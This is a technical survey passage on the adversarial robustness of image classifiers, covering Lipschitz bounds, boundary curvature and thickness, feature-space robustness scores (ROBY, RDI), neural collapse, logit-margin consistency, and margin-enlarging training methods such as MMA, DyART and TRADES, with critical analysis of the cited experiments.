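*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) gives up exactness for speed. It computes a certified upper bound on the L2 Lipschitz constant of a feedforward network within a ball, and its computation time grows linearly with the number of layers. At each layer, it finds the range of values that each unit can receive from inputs in the ball. A ReLU unit that receives only positive values has a slope of exactly 1, and one that receives only negative values has a slope of 0. The method uses these narrower slope ranges to solve a small optimisation problem for the layer, then passes the result to the next layer. As the ball shrinks, the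 bound approaches the network's slope at the ball's centre.

Xu and Sivaranjani ran one set of tests on 20 random ReLU networks with five inputs, two outputs, 5 to 25 layers and 10 to 60 units per layer. These networks are very different from the image classifiers for which Weng and colleagues designed CLEVER, but Xu and Sivaranjani also tested larger random networks and networks trained on MNIST. Unlike a CLEVER score, a radius calculated from their limit is guaranteed, though it may be small.

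### Curvature of the boundary

The slope of the scores says nothing about the direction in which the boundary turns. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2018), in *Empirical study of the topology and geometry of deep networks*, measured this at the boundary point nearest to each of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, for two convolutional networks called LeNet and NiN. Let F be the score gap between the two classes that meet at that point, and H its Hessian there. The curvature of the boundary along a direction v that is tangent to it is

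vᵀHv / (‖v‖² × length of F's gradient).

In 3,072 dimensions, the boundary has 3,071 principal curvatures at each point, which measure how much it bends along perpendicular tangent directions chosen to follow the strongest bends. Fawzi and colleagues found that the large majority were close to zero on average, so the boundary was nearly flat in most directions and clearly curved in a few. In those few directions, it bent more one way than the other.

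Different images shared many of the curved directions. Fawzi and colleagues collected the most curved directions at 100 training images and extracted 200 common ones. The boundary was also unusually curved along the leading common directions near other images. For several kinds of image change, the table shows the fraction of the change's L2 length that lies in the span of these 200 directions.

| Change to the image | LeNet | NiN |
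|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Adversarial perturbation | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Difference between two images | 0.10 | 0.09 |

The figure for noise matches what chance predicts, since √(200/3,072) is 0.255. The 200 directions are 6.5% of all dimensions but contain 41% of the squared length of the adversarial perturbation for LeNet and 36% for NiN. LeNet misclassified far more images when noise lay within the space they span than when it lay outside. The association is strong, but more than half of the squared length of a typical adversarial perturbation lies outside that space.

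The shortest adversarial perturbation meets the boundary at a right angle, so it is perpendicular to every tangent direction at that point, including those in which the boundary curves. Adversarial perturbations nevertheless follow curved directions, probably because the boundary's perpendicular turns towards a curved direction as one moves along it. A direction that is tangent and curved near one image can therefore become the direction of attack near another.

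Even a flat boundary can lie very close to the data, so this does not show that curvature makes networks vulnerable. The formula also does not suit ReLU networks, whose gradients change only in jumps. For these networks, one has to compare gradients at points a finite distance apart, and the result can change with that distance.

The same study examined the shape of the regions that the boundary separates. For the ImageNet network CaffeNet, it searched for paths between 3,000 pairs of inputs with the same predicted label, requiring each path to stay inside that label's region. It found a path for every pair, even when one input was an adversarial example or a perturbed random image, and the paths were on average only about 0.01% longer than a straight line. This is evidence that the regions are connected, but not proof, because dense sampling along a path can miss a very thin strip of another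 class. The regions are not convex, however. On the ImageNet networks tested, a random blend of two images from one region stayed in that region about 80% of the time, and blends of more images stayed in it much less often.

### Boundary thickness

Yang, Khanna and colleagues (2020), in *Boundary thickness and robustness in learning models*, measure how gradually a network's confidence changes across the boundary. They take a line segment from an input x_r, which the network assigns to class i, to an input x_s, which it assigns to class j. At each point of the segment, let g be the softmax probability of class i minus that of class j. Boundary thickness is the average, over many such segments, of

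the length of the part of the segment where α < g < β.

In the experiments, x_r is a random training image, x_s is an adversarial version of it made by an L2 attack targeting a random class, α is 0 and β is 0.75. The measure is therefore the distance over which the network's preference for the original class falls from 0.75 to 0.

The input margin is the special case where x_s is the nearest boundary point, α = 0 and β = 1, so the full length of the segment counts. The smallest input margin over a dataset, rather than the average, is the classifier's margin on that dataset.

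With β below 1, thickness depends on confidence as well as distance. In the linear example with weights of ±0.01 and a score gap of 1, the boundary is at an L2 distance of 1.80. The value of g at the input is 0.46, so the whole distance to the boundary counts toward the thickness, which is also 1.80. If the weights and the constant are multiplied by ten, g stays above 0.75 until the last 0.35 before the boundary, so the thickness falls to 0.35 while the input margin remains 1.80. If thickness predicts robustness, it must be because training methods that produce gradual transitions also tend to move the boundary away from the data.

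Yang, Khanna and colleagues adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, varying one setting at a time: the learning rate, two penalties on large weights, the length of training, and cutout, which blanks out part of each training image. Networks with thicker boundaries had higher robust accuracy on test images and a smaller gap between robust accuracy on training and test images. Boundary thickness distinguished the more robust networks from the less robust ones, but the average margin did not. The smallest margin was almost zero for every network.

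Yang, Khanna and colleagues conclude that thickness is a better indicator of robustness than margin, but their comparison is weaker evidence against margin than it appears. The L-infinity margins of correctly classified test inputs determine robust accuracy at 8/255, so a measured margin can fail to track robust accuracy only if it is inaccurate, comes from other inputs, uses another norm or is an average that obscures the inputs near the threshold. They approximated the margin along the direction of an attack and averaged it. They present the comparison as a graph without correlation coefficients, and all the networks in it share one architecture and one dataset. The comparison therefore shows only that this estimate of the average margin was less informative than thickness among networks that differed in how strongly they overfitted.

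A thicker boundary does not guarantee much adversarial robustness. Mixup, which trains a network on blends of two images with correspondingly blended labels, gave thicker boundaries than ordinary training on several architectures. Those networks were also more accurate on images with fog, blur and other common corruptions. But the CIFAR-10 accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained with mixup fell from 96.0% on clean images to 2.0% under 20 steps of PGD at 8/255. A variant that also blends images with pure noise thickened the boundary further and raised accuracy under attack to 11.7%. The adversarially trained network from Madry and colleagues has 44.04% accuracy under AutoAttack at the same budget.

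## Class distances and logit margins as cheap robustness scores

CLEVER and boundary thickness are slow to compute because they need many gradients or an attack for each image. Some researchers have therefore looked for scores that need only one forward pass per unaltered test image. They expect a robust network's internal representation to group each class into a tight cluster, far from the others. These feature-space distances, unlike distances between classes in pixel space, differ between networks, so they might show which of two networks is harder to attack.

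### Two scores built from class centres

In most classifiers, all the layers except the last turn an image into a list of numbers, its feature vector. The last layer then computes each class score as a weighted sum of those numbers. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *ROBY*, proposed a score that works on the feature vectors:

1. Pass the test images through the network and collect their feature vectors.
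2. Average the feature vectors of each class to find its centre.
3. For each class, compute the average distance from its feature vectors to its centre. This is the class's spread.
4. For each pair of classes, add the two spreads and subtract the distance between the two centres.
5. Rescale the results and average them over all pairs.

A lower ROBY value is meant to indicate a more robust network. One equation in the paper subtracts the spread from 1, which would make tight clusters look worse, but step 4 of the paper's algorithm uses the spread itself, which fits the intended meaning.

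Song, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *RDI*, proposed the Robustness Difference Index, which groups images by the label the network predicts. IntraD is the spread from step 3, averaged over all classes. InterD is the average distance from the class centres to the mean of all the centres. The index is

RDI = (InterD − IntraD) / max(InterD, IntraD).

It lies between −1 and 1, and a higher value is meant to indicate a more robust network.

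Suppose a network has a single feature, which takes the values 1 and 3 on the two images of class A, and 9 and 11 on the two images of class B. The class centres are 2 and 10, and every image is 1 away from its centre, so IntraD is 1. The mean of the centres is 6, and each centre is 4 away from it, so InterD is 4. RDI is (4 − 1)/4 = 0.75. If every image were 2 away from its centre, RDI would fall to 0.5.

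Doubling every feature leaves RDI at 0.75 but changes ROBY's value before rescaling from 1 + 1 − 8 = −6 to −12, which is why ROBY needs step 5. Song and colleagues object that the min–max normalisation in this step means results can't be compared between networks, because it maps the smallest value within a network to 0 and the largest to 1. For example, centre distances of 1, 2 and 3 become 0, 0.5 and 1, but so do distances of 10, 11 and 12. Song and colleagues also object that ROBY gives separation too much weight, because it measures spread from a centre but separation between two centres.

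### Agreement with attack success

Chen and colleagues trained ten ordinary networks on each of CIFAR-10, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and attacked them with PGD. The correlation between ROBY and the attack's success rate ranged from 0.89 to 0.98, depending on the dataset and the norm. Computing ROBY took about 0.2 seconds per network, while the attack took 16 to 31 seconds.

Song and colleagues tested 31 image classifiers on five datasets with four attacks: PGD, the related RFGSM, Carlini and Wagner's attack, and Square. Within each dataset, ranking the classifiers by RDI gave exactly the same order as ranking them by average resistance to the four attacks. The two rankings also matched for five speech-recognition networks under an audio attack. RDI took 4.43 seconds on average, about a thirtieth of PGD's 133.39 seconds. On a dataset with 200 classes, RDI took 9 seconds and ROBY took 220, because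 ROBY compares all 19,900 pairs of classes.

The table gives their results for CIFAR-10.

| Network | Clean accuracy | PGD success | Square success | ROBY | RDI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 81.3% | 90.6% | 92.2% | 0.439 | 0.395 |
| ResNet101 | 83.4% | 82.1% | 86.7% | 0.384 | 0.432 |
| ResNet50 | 84.2% | 79.7% | 83.9% | 0.506 | 0.442 |
| DenseNet121 | 84.0% | 78.3% | 82.9% | 0.489 | 0.445 |
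| DenseNet161 | 82.1% | 76.2% | 83.0% | 0.440 | 0.475 |
| AlexNet | 80.8% | 72.7% | 78.8% | 0.413 | 0.485 |

ROBY did much worse here than in its original test. Its correlation with average attack success, calculated from the published figures, is about −0.04 on CIFAR-10 and −0.33 on MNIST, though both should be strongly positive. Song and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own score, and their version of ROBY may differ in detail from the original. Even so, the high correlations in the original test clearly depend on which networks are tested or how the score is implemented.

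### Weak attacks on undefended networks

RDI's perfect ordering is weaker evidence than it appears, because the attack success rates in the table are too low to be a good measure of robustness. The CIFAR-10 budget was 0.1, more than three times the usual 8/255, yet PGD still failed on 9% to 27% of the images. In *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023) reduced ordinary networks to 0% accuracy at 8/255, also with ten steps of PGD.

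The likely reason is that the steps were too small. Song and colleagues used ten steps of 0.0025, so PGD could move a pixel value by at most 0.025 from its starting point, a quarter of the budget. PGD must have missed adversarial examples, because Square succeeded more often on all 18 of their MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, even though it had only 200 iterations on CIFAR-10.

The attack settings in the ROBY paper are harder to interpret because Chen and colleagues give a budget of 1.0 and a step size of 2 for CIFAR-10 without stating the unit. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an L-infinity budget of 1.0 lets the attacker turn any image into any other, so any failure is due to the attack method. If they run from 0 to 255, the budget is an eighth of the usual one and a single step exceeds it. The reported L-infinity success rates ranged from 38.5% to 89.3%.

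Neither paper used AutoAttack. A stronger attack at these budgets would probably have reduced nearly all the ordinary networks to near-zero robust accuracy, leaving almost no differences for a score to predict. The correlations therefore show that feature distances can predict how often a particular weak attack fails. That failure rate may depend on how easy the network's gradients are to follow as well as on the input margin.

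Clean accuracy may also explain part of the agreement. On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy and RDI rank the six networks in the same order. On the 200-class dataset, the two rankings differ only by one swap between neighbours. An accurate network tends to have well-separated clusters, and if the success rate counts images that the network misclassified before the attack, a more accurate network also looks more robust. Clean accuracy can't explain the CIFAR-10 result, where AlexNet has the lowest clean accuracy and the highest RDI.

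### ROBY before and after adversarial training

Adversarial training provides a clearer test because it makes a large difference to robustness. Chen and colleagues trained each of their networks again with equal numbers of clean and adversarial images. These are some of the CIFAR-10 results, with ROBY computed on clean test images:

| Network | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
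| ResNet101 | 0.2088 | 0.2061 |
| DenseNet | 0.3148 | 0.3084 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.3480 | 0.3567 |
| ResNet50 | 0.4138 | 0.4133 |
| AlexNet | 0.4853 | 0.4072 |
| SqueezeNet | 0.6274 | 0.6003 |

Chen and colleagues say that the robust networks have lower values on all three datasets. That is true for 29 of the 30 networks, but the value for MobileNetV2 on CIFAR-10 rose. Six of the ten CIFAR-10 networks changed by less than 0.02, which is small compared with the differences of up to 0.42 among the undefended networks. By this score, the undefended ResNet101 is far more robust than the adversarially trained SqueezeNet. Some networks on the other datasets changed more. For example, the value for Inception V1 on Fashion-MNIST fell from 0.6853 to 0.4779.

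ROBY fell further when Chen and colleagues computed it on adversarial images, for example from 0.4353 to 0.2273 for ResNet101. But this version requires an attack, so it loses the score's main advantage. Song and colleagues report that almost all adversarially trained networks had a higher RDI than their ordinary counterparts, but they show this only in a graph.

### Distant clusters with a nearby boundary

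Even with perfect measurements, distances between clusters cannot determine the input margin. Consider a classifier with one input value and two classes, whose inputs are tightly clustered at −1 and +1. Its only feature is

φ(x) = tanh(50(x − t)),

and it predicts the class from the sign of φ, so the decision boundary is at x = t. The factor 50 makes the rise of tanh from −1 to +1 very steep. The table compares two values of t.

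| | t = 0 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Feature at x = −1 | −1.0000 | −1.0000 |
| Feature at x = +1 | 1.0000 | 0.9999 |
| Distance between class centres | 2.0000 | 1.9999 |
| Distance from −1 to the boundary | 1 | 1.9 |
| Distance from +1 to the boundary | 1 | 0.1 |

In both cases, the features form two tight clusters about 2 apart, so RDI is almost exactly 1, its maximum, and ROBY before rescaling is almost exactly −2. Yet an attacker with a perturbation budget of 0.2 cannot fool the classifier on any input when t = 0, but can fool it on every input in the +1 class when t = 0.9. The average logit margin doesn't distinguish the two classifiers either, because it is practically the same for both.

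Both scores use the features only at the data points, but the boundary usually lies between them, where there are few or no images. Song and colleagues argue that tighter or more distant clusters put images farther from the boundary. This is plausible in feature space, but the attacker moves the input. As with logit margins, converting a feature-space distance into an input distance requires a local Lipschitz constant, here that of the features. If this constant is L, a feature-space distance D guarantees an input margin of only D/L. In the example, D is about 1 for both values of t, but the slope of φ reaches 50 at the boundary, so the guaranteed margin is only 0.02 if the ball around the input includes the boundary.

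### Neural collapse

Ordinary training produces something close to the tanh example. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained 480 networks of three kinds on seven image datasets and continued long after the networks had stopped making errors on the training images. During this terminal phase, the feature vectors approached a simple arrangement that they call neural collapse:

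- The spread within each class shrank towards zero.
- The class centres, measured from their common mean, approached equal lengths and equal angles, as far apart as possible. With C classes, the cosine of each angle approaches −1/(C − 1), so for ten classes the angle is about 96 degrees.
- The weights that the last layer uses for each class lined up with that class's centre.
- The network came to predict the class with the nearest centre.

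If collapse were complete, IntraD would be zero and RDI would be 1 on the training images for every such network, wherever its boundary lay.

Papyan and colleagues found that robustness tended to improve as collapse proceeded. Su and colleagues tested the collapsed clusters under attack by training two kinds of convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for 400 epochs, then attacking the training images with PGD. An attack at 8/255 reduced accuracy to 0%, and the perturbed images no longer formed tight clusters. When they chose a target class for each image, the perturbed feature vector landed almost exactly at the centre of the target class. They describe this as a leap from one cluster to another. A barely visible change to an image can therefore move its feature vector between clusters that are far apart.

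The two sets of results are compatible because the input margin may grow during the terminal phase and still remain far below 8/255 for nearly every image.

Su and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks collapse too. Clean and perturbed training images form the same arrangement, but with more spread within each class than in ordinary networks. On the training images, a score that rewards tight clusters would therefore tend to be better for the ordinary network, even though that network is far less robust. Collapse was much weaker under TRADES, another robust training method, which penalises differences between a network's predictions for an image and its perturbed version, although the TRADES networks fitted the training data equally well. Collapse is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for robustness.

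In the early layers of ordinary networks, the features of adversarial images stayed more tightly clustered. Many of these images were classified correctly when assigned to the nearest class centre in those layers. Su and colleagues call the resulting classifiers surprisingly robust, but the images were generated by using PGD to attack the full network's output. An attack aimed at the early layers might be much more effective.

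### When logit margins rank images correctly

A more modest use of clean data is to predict which images a given network is most likely to misclassify under attack. Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, call a network margin-consistent if its logit margins rank all inputs in the same order as its input margins, which are the inputs' distances to the decision boundary. Their logit margin is the predicted class's logit minus the next-highest logit, so it can be computed without knowing the true label.

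Ngnawé and colleagues prove that a network is margin-consistent if and only if, for every budget, some logit-margin threshold separates the vulnerable images from the rest. The vulnerable images are those within the budget of the decision boundary, and their logit margins are at or below the threshold. Suppose a network that is not margin-consistent gives image A an input margin of 0.02 and a logit margin of 3, and image B an input margin of 0.05 and a logit margin of 2. At a budget of 8/255 (about 0.031), only A is vulnerable, but any threshold high enough to flag A also flags B.

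Margin consistency compares inputs within one network, so multiplying all the scores by ten does not change whether it holds. In exact arithmetic, the tanh classifier is margin-consistent for both values of t, because tanh(50d) always rises with the distance d to the boundary. At t = 0.9, the feature at +1 is only about 0.00009 smaller in magnitude than the feature at −1, but the ranking still puts +1 closer to the boundary. An average over all the inputs, such as RDI, does not show this difference.

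A Lipschitz constant L for the score gap only caps the logit margin at L times the input margin, so it does not make a network margin-consistent. With L = 10, one image could have an input margin of 0.1 and a logit margin of 0.9, while another has an input margin of 0.2 and a logit margin of 0.5. Both satisfy the bound, but the second image has the larger input margin and the smaller logit margin.

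### Tests on robust networks

Ngnawé and colleagues tested whether real networks are margin-consistent, using 19 robust networks for CIFAR-10 and 13 for CIFAR-100, most of them from RobustBench. They left out ordinary networks because nearly all images are vulnerable there, so there is little to detect. For each of the 10,000 test images, they estimated the L-infinity input margin with the FAB attack, without limiting the size of the perturbation. As a check, they compared the share of correctly classified images with an estimated margin above 8/255 with the robust accuracy under AutoAttack. The two differed by 1.3 percentage points on average for CIFAR-10 and 0.48 for CIFAR-100.

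They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of image pairs that have the same order under both margins minus the share that have opposite orders. Without ties, a τ of 0.75 means that 87.5% of pairs are in the same order. The table gives the range of τ for each group of networks, with the two exceptions shown separately.

| Networks | Norm | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|
| 17 for CIFAR-10 | L-infinity | 0.68 to 0.82 |
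| 2 exceptions for CIFAR-10 | L-infinity | 0.28 and 0.43 |
| 13 for CIFAR-100 | L-infinity | 0.74 to 0.85 |
| 10 for CIFAR-10 | L2 | 0.66 to 0.80 |
| 5 for ImageNet (1,000 images) | L-infinity | 0.63 to 0.78 |

These correlations are strong but well short of perfect. In the 30 CIFAR networks with high L-infinity correlations, a threshold that caught 95% of the vulnerable images at 8/255 also flagged 12% to 33% of the images that were not vulnerable. In the two exceptions, it flagged about 83% of the non-vulnerable images.

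Each network needs its own logit-margin threshold. The threshold that detected 95% of vulnerable images was 11.04 for a network with 36.91% robust accuracy and 1.20 for one with 51.06%. An image with a logit margin of 5 would therefore be flagged as vulnerable in the first network but not in the second. The strength of the correlation (τ) did not depend on robust accuracy, so a high τ doesn't show that a network is robust.

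Ngnawé and colleagues suggest that the correlation appears when the feature layers preserve distances up to a constant factor, at least in the directions that lead to the boundary. They found that the input margin correlated with the feature-space distance between an image and its nearest adversarial example, and that this distance correlated with the logit margin. Preserving distances is sufficient for margin consistency but not necessary, as the tanh classifier shows.

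### The two exceptions and a learned correction

Both exceptions came from training methods that try to enlarge the input margin directly. One had 63.89% robust accuracy, among the highest in the test, so poor robustness does not explain its weak correlation. Perhaps these methods move the boundary without changing the logit margins in proportion, but the experiments do not establish this. An L2 network from the same line of work as the weakest exception had a τ of 0.66, so the training method does not always produce a weak correlation.

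Part of the error could come from using the logit margin instead of the true distance in feature space, which also depends on the last layer's weights. Correcting for this raised τ only from 0.28 to 0.32 and from 0.43 to 0.45 in the two exceptions. Training a small additional network to predict input margins from feature vectors was more effective. Trained on 5,000 images whose margins had been estimated by attack, it raised τ to 0.57 and 0.62 and reduced the share of robust images wrongly flagged from about 83% to 51% and 33%. The features evidently contained information about the input margin that was missing from the logit margin, though extracting it required attacks on thousands of images.

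### Uses of margin consistency

Every prediction already provides a logit margin, so a system could use it to decide which images need a slower check, such as a stronger attack or a formal proof. Ngnawé and colleagues also use the margin to estimate robust accuracy. They attack a small random sample of test images, choose the logit threshold that best reproduces the sample's robust accuracy, and count the correctly classified images above that threshold in the whole test set. With 300 attacked images, the average error was below 2 percentage points for most networks, but the method failed for the two exceptions. The method saves less computation than it may seem to, because if the true robust accuracy is 50%, reporting the robust accuracy of 300 random images gives an average error of about 2.3 points.

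The tests cover clean images from the same distribution as the training data. Ngnawé and colleagues also checked that adversarial examples from FAB had small logit margins and would be flagged. But FAB's examples lie almost on the boundary, where the logit margin is close to zero. An attacker with some perturbation budget left could continue past the boundary until the wrong class had a large lead. Neural collapse could also be a problem, because if all the images of a class had the same feature vector, they would have the same logit margin and could not be ranked by it. Real networks do not collapse completely, and Ngnawé and colleagues think the remaining differences carry the information about distance.

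In *Margin-Consistent Deep Subtyping of Invasive Lung Adenocarcinoma via Perturbation Fidelity*, Sabouri Rad, Huang and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to microscope images of lung cancer. They trained networks to recognise five tumour growth patterns in 143 slides, gave more weight to slides with small logit margins, and added two terms to the loss that shape the clusters in feature space. Their best network's accuracy rose from 91.73% to 95.89%. They report Kendall correlations of 0.88 in training and 0.64 in validation as support for margin consistency, but these compare logit margins with margins in feature space, which should largely agree in any network because the last layer is linear. They did not compare logit margins with input margins or report accuracy under adversarial attack, so their claim to have solved adversarial vulnerability in this field remains untested.

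## Training for larger margins and smoother boundaries

Cross-entropy decreases as the score gap at each training image widens, but it has no term for the image's distance to the decision boundary. It is almost the same for both boundary positions of the tanh classifier in the previous section. Any preference for the more distant boundary must come from the training algorithm or from an extra term in the loss.

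### The implicit bias of gradient descent

Many parameter settings can fit the same training data, and gradient descent's tendency to reach some of them rather than others is called its implicit bias. For linear classifiers, Daniel Soudry and colleagues proved that training with cross-entropy eventually leads to the boundary with the largest margin.

The results for deep networks are weaker. As Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, explain, earlier proofs cover gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Once a suitable two-class ReLU network Φ labels every training example correctly, the direction of its parameters θ approaches a stationary point of the problem

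minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to y_i Φ(θ; x_i) ≥ 1 for every example i,

where y_i is +1 or −1. The problem involves the size of the parameters and the scores at the examples, not distances between inputs. In a linear classifier, small weights mean a gentle slope and so a distant boundary, but this link is much looser in a deep network. Spencer Frei and colleagues, and separately Odelia Melamed and colleagues, found settings in which the limiting network has a provably smaller input margin than necessary.

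Smorodinsky and colleagues studied a case where the limit is as robust as possible and asked how long gradient descent takes to get there. Their network has one input and two ReLU neurons:

Φ(x) = max(0, w₁x + b₁) − max(0, w₂x + b₂).

The two training examples are −1 and +1, so the best boundary is at 0, with a margin of 1. For almost all starting points that already classify both examples well enough, the gap between the margin and 1 shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is the number of training steps.

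Each neuron ends up responding to only one of the examples, and the boundary then lies at

x* = (b₂ − b₁)/(w₁ − w₂).

The numerator approaches a constant that depends on the starting parameters. The denominator grows like ln t, because the loss and its gradient shrink as the scores grow.

Suppose w₁ starts at 3, w₂ at −1 and both biases at 0, with a step size of 0.05. The boundary starts at 0, the best position. Under the paper's update rules, it moves to about 0.14 after 1,000 steps, then back toward 0, reaching about 0.08 after a million. Reaching a margin of 0.99 would take about 7 × 10^43 steps.

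Smorodinsky and colleagues call this rate prohibitively slow and think larger networks are unlikely to do better. But in this example the margin never falls below 0.86, so slow convergence does little harm. Ordinary image classifiers have almost no robust accuracy at 8/255, more likely because the limiting solution is itself not robust than because convergence is slow.

### A penalty on the linearised margin

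Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification*, added the missing distance to the loss. For an image x of class y and a rival class i, they estimate the distance to the boundary with the linear formula,

D_i(x) = (f_y(x) − f_i(x)) / (dual norm of the gradient of f_y − f_i at x),

and add a penalty of max(0, γ − D_i(x)), where γ is the desired margin. If the rival leads, D_i is negative and the penalty exceeds γ. The penalties for different rivals are combined by taking their sum or their maximum, and a small amount of cross-entropy stabilises training. The same formula can also enforce a margin in the network's hidden layers.

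Differentiating the denominator would require second derivatives, so Elsayed and colleagues treat it as a constant in each update. With this simplification, a training step on ImageNet took about 1.6 times as long as with cross-entropy.

They tested the networks with the fast gradient sign method and an iterated version of it. On MNIST, with a perturbation budget of 0.1 and perturbations made for a different network, accuracy rose from 67% with cross-entropy to 90% with the best margin penalty. In a similar test on CIFAR-10 with the same budget, accuracy rose by about 14 points. In a single-step attack on the ImageNet network itself, it rose from 33% to 44%. One of the MNIST margin networks also did better under these attacks than a network trained on adversarial examples.

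These attacks are too weak to establish robustness. Under them, the ordinary ImageNet network still had 33% accuracy at a budget of 0.1, although stronger attacks reduce ordinary networks to almost zero at much smaller budgets. The linear estimate can also be far too large. For the score gap tanh(x) at x = 2, the penalty would be zero even with γ = 10, although the boundary is only 2 away. Because training holds the denominator constant, each update pushes toward a wider score gap at the clean image, as cross-entropy already does.

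### MMA training

Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, showed where an update has to act to enlarge the margin. Max-Margin Adversarial (MMA) training aims to minimise

sum over correctly classified images of max(0, d_max − d(x)) + β × the ordinary loss on misclassified images,

where d(x) is the input margin and d_max is a cap beyond which a larger margin earns nothing. Under smoothness conditions, the gradient of d(x) with respect to the network's parameters is proportional to the gradient of the logit margin at the nearest boundary point. Raising the true class's lead at that point brings the point inside the class's region, which pushes the boundary away from the image.

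The algorithm attacks each correctly classified image with PGD and searches along the resulting direction for the point where the predicted label changes. If that point is within d_max of the image, the algorithm trains on it, so each image has a perturbation budget equal to its own estimated margin. Ding and colleagues also give the clean images a third of the weight in the loss, because without this the loss became so flat around the images that PGD was less effective at finding boundary points.

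Their analysis also shows a weakness in adversarial training with a fixed budget. Reducing the worst loss within the budget raises a lower bound on an image's margin if the budget is smaller than the margin, but only an upper bound if the budget is larger, in which case the margin may shrink. For example, suppose the true class's lead at distance t from an image is 1 − t, so the margin is 1. If training uses a budget of 2, the lead at that distance is −1. An update could raise it to −0.5 and still move the boundary in to a distance of 0.8.

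Ding and colleagues tracked the L2 margins of 500 CIFAR-10 training images. After adversarial training with a budget of 2.5, 37.8% were below 0.05, compared with 20.4% after MMA training with a cap of 3.0. Large fixed budgets can also make training fail. Adversarial training with an L-infinity budget of 24/255 gave 10.90% clean accuracy, which is about chance level. Increasing the budget gradually from zero over 50 epochs raised clean accuracy to 58.36% and gave 41.13% robust accuracy at 8/255.

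### Conflicts between examples

Moving the boundary away from one image can bring it closer to another. In the two-neuron network, the margins of the two examples add up to 2 while the boundary lies between them, so enlarging one margin shrinks the other by the same amount. A deep network can bend its boundary, so it may be able to enlarge both margins. However, the same parameters determine the boundary near every image, and an update that reduces the total loss may still shrink some margins.

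Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness*, derived a formula for how fast the boundary moves relative to each image. If z is the boundary point nearest to the image, then

speed = (rate at which training raises the logit margin at z) ÷ (dual norm of the logit margin's input gradient at z).

A positive speed means the image's margin is growing. For example, if a small update raises the logit margin at z by 0.02 and the gradient's dual norm is 4, the boundary moves about 0.005 farther from the image.

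Researchers applied one step of adversarial training at 8/255 to a batch of CIFAR-10 images, starting from two partly trained networks. One had undergone ordinary training and had no robust accuracy, while the other had 42% robust accuracy under PGD. Among correctly classified images with margins below 8/255, 28.8% in one network and 29.4% in the other ended up closer to the boundary, even though the update was computed on those same images. The experiment covered only a single step, so it does not show that the same images keep losing margin throughout training.

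Most of these conflicts are probably not forced by the positions of the images. Even the closest CIFAR-10 training images of different classes are far enough apart for both to have margins above 8/255. A better update might therefore avoid some of the losses.

### DyART

Dynamics-Aware Robust Training (DyART), the method that Xu and colleagues propose, is meant to reduce such conflicts. It adds λ times the average of a cost h(R) to the cross-entropy on clean images, where R is an image's margin and

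h(R) = exp(−αR)/α if R < r₀, and 0 otherwise.

The loss falls as the margin grows, most steeply when the margin is small. To lower the total loss, an update must make the sum of the boundary's speeds, weighted by exp(−αR), positive. Reducing the margin of a vulnerable image therefore raises the loss more than reducing the margin of a safer one by the same amount.

Finding the nearest boundary point with FAB requires one linear approximation for each rival class. To save time, DyART replaces the highest rival score with a smooth maximum of all the rival scores, so one approximation is enough. The resulting soft boundary is never farther from the image than the real one. DyART trains with cross-entropy alone for the first ten epochs because the method needs correctly classified images.

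Among images with margins below 4/255, one DyART step from the ordinarily trained network reduced the share losing margin from 29.2% to 15.3%. But giving more weight to vulnerable images seems to contribute little to the final robustness. In the main CIFAR-10 experiment, α was 3 and the cut-off r₀ was 16/255, so an image just inside the cut-off still had 83% of the weight of one on the decision boundary. In a separate test, Xu and colleagues set α to 0, which weights all images inside the cut-off equally. Robust accuracy at 8/255 was 49.65%, compared with 50.03% at α = 8. Clean accuracy differed more, at 83.85% for α = 0 and 85.64% for α = 8.

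Concentrating on the smallest margins is not always the best way to raise robust accuracy, which counts only how many margins exceed the attack budget. With a budget of 8/255, or about 0.031, an image with a margin of 0.030 needs only a tiny increase to exceed it, while one with a margin of 0.001 needs a large one. However, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mind Your Margin and Boundary* that the smallest margins govern robust error. They work on dataset distillation, which compresses a training set into a few synthetic images, and train first on the images with the smallest logit margins under attack. They report an average gain of 2.8% over earlier robust distillation methods, but their method also adds a loss that separates the classes in feature space, so the gain may not come from the training order alone.

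MMA and DyART change the scores at boundary points rather than at the clean image. This may be why logit margins predicted input margins poorly in the two exceptions that Ngnawé and colleagues found.

### TRADES

TRADES limits how much the output can change near an image. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019), which introduced it, divides robust error into two parts. Natural error is the share of clean inputs that the network misclassifies, and boundary error is the share that it classifies correctly but an attacker can push across the boundary. The loss has a term for each:

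cross-entropy at x + β × maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of KL(p(x + δ) ‖ p(x)).

Here p is the list of softmax probabilities, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one list differs from another. Suppose a two-class network gives the true class a probability of 0.9 on the clean image. If the worst perturbation lowers this to 0.8, the divergence is 0.044, and with β = 6 the penalty is 0.27. If it lowers the probability to 0.5, the penalty is 3.07. The cross-entropy is only 0.11 in both cases, so the penalty dominates the loss when an attack nearly changes the label.

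The penalty does not use the true label, so for a misclassified image it discourages changes to the wrong answer, while the cross-entropy term pushes the network towards the right one. The penalty can also be used to train on unlabelled images. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) describes a version in which a network trained in the ordinary way supplies the missing labels and the probabilities that the output under attack should match.

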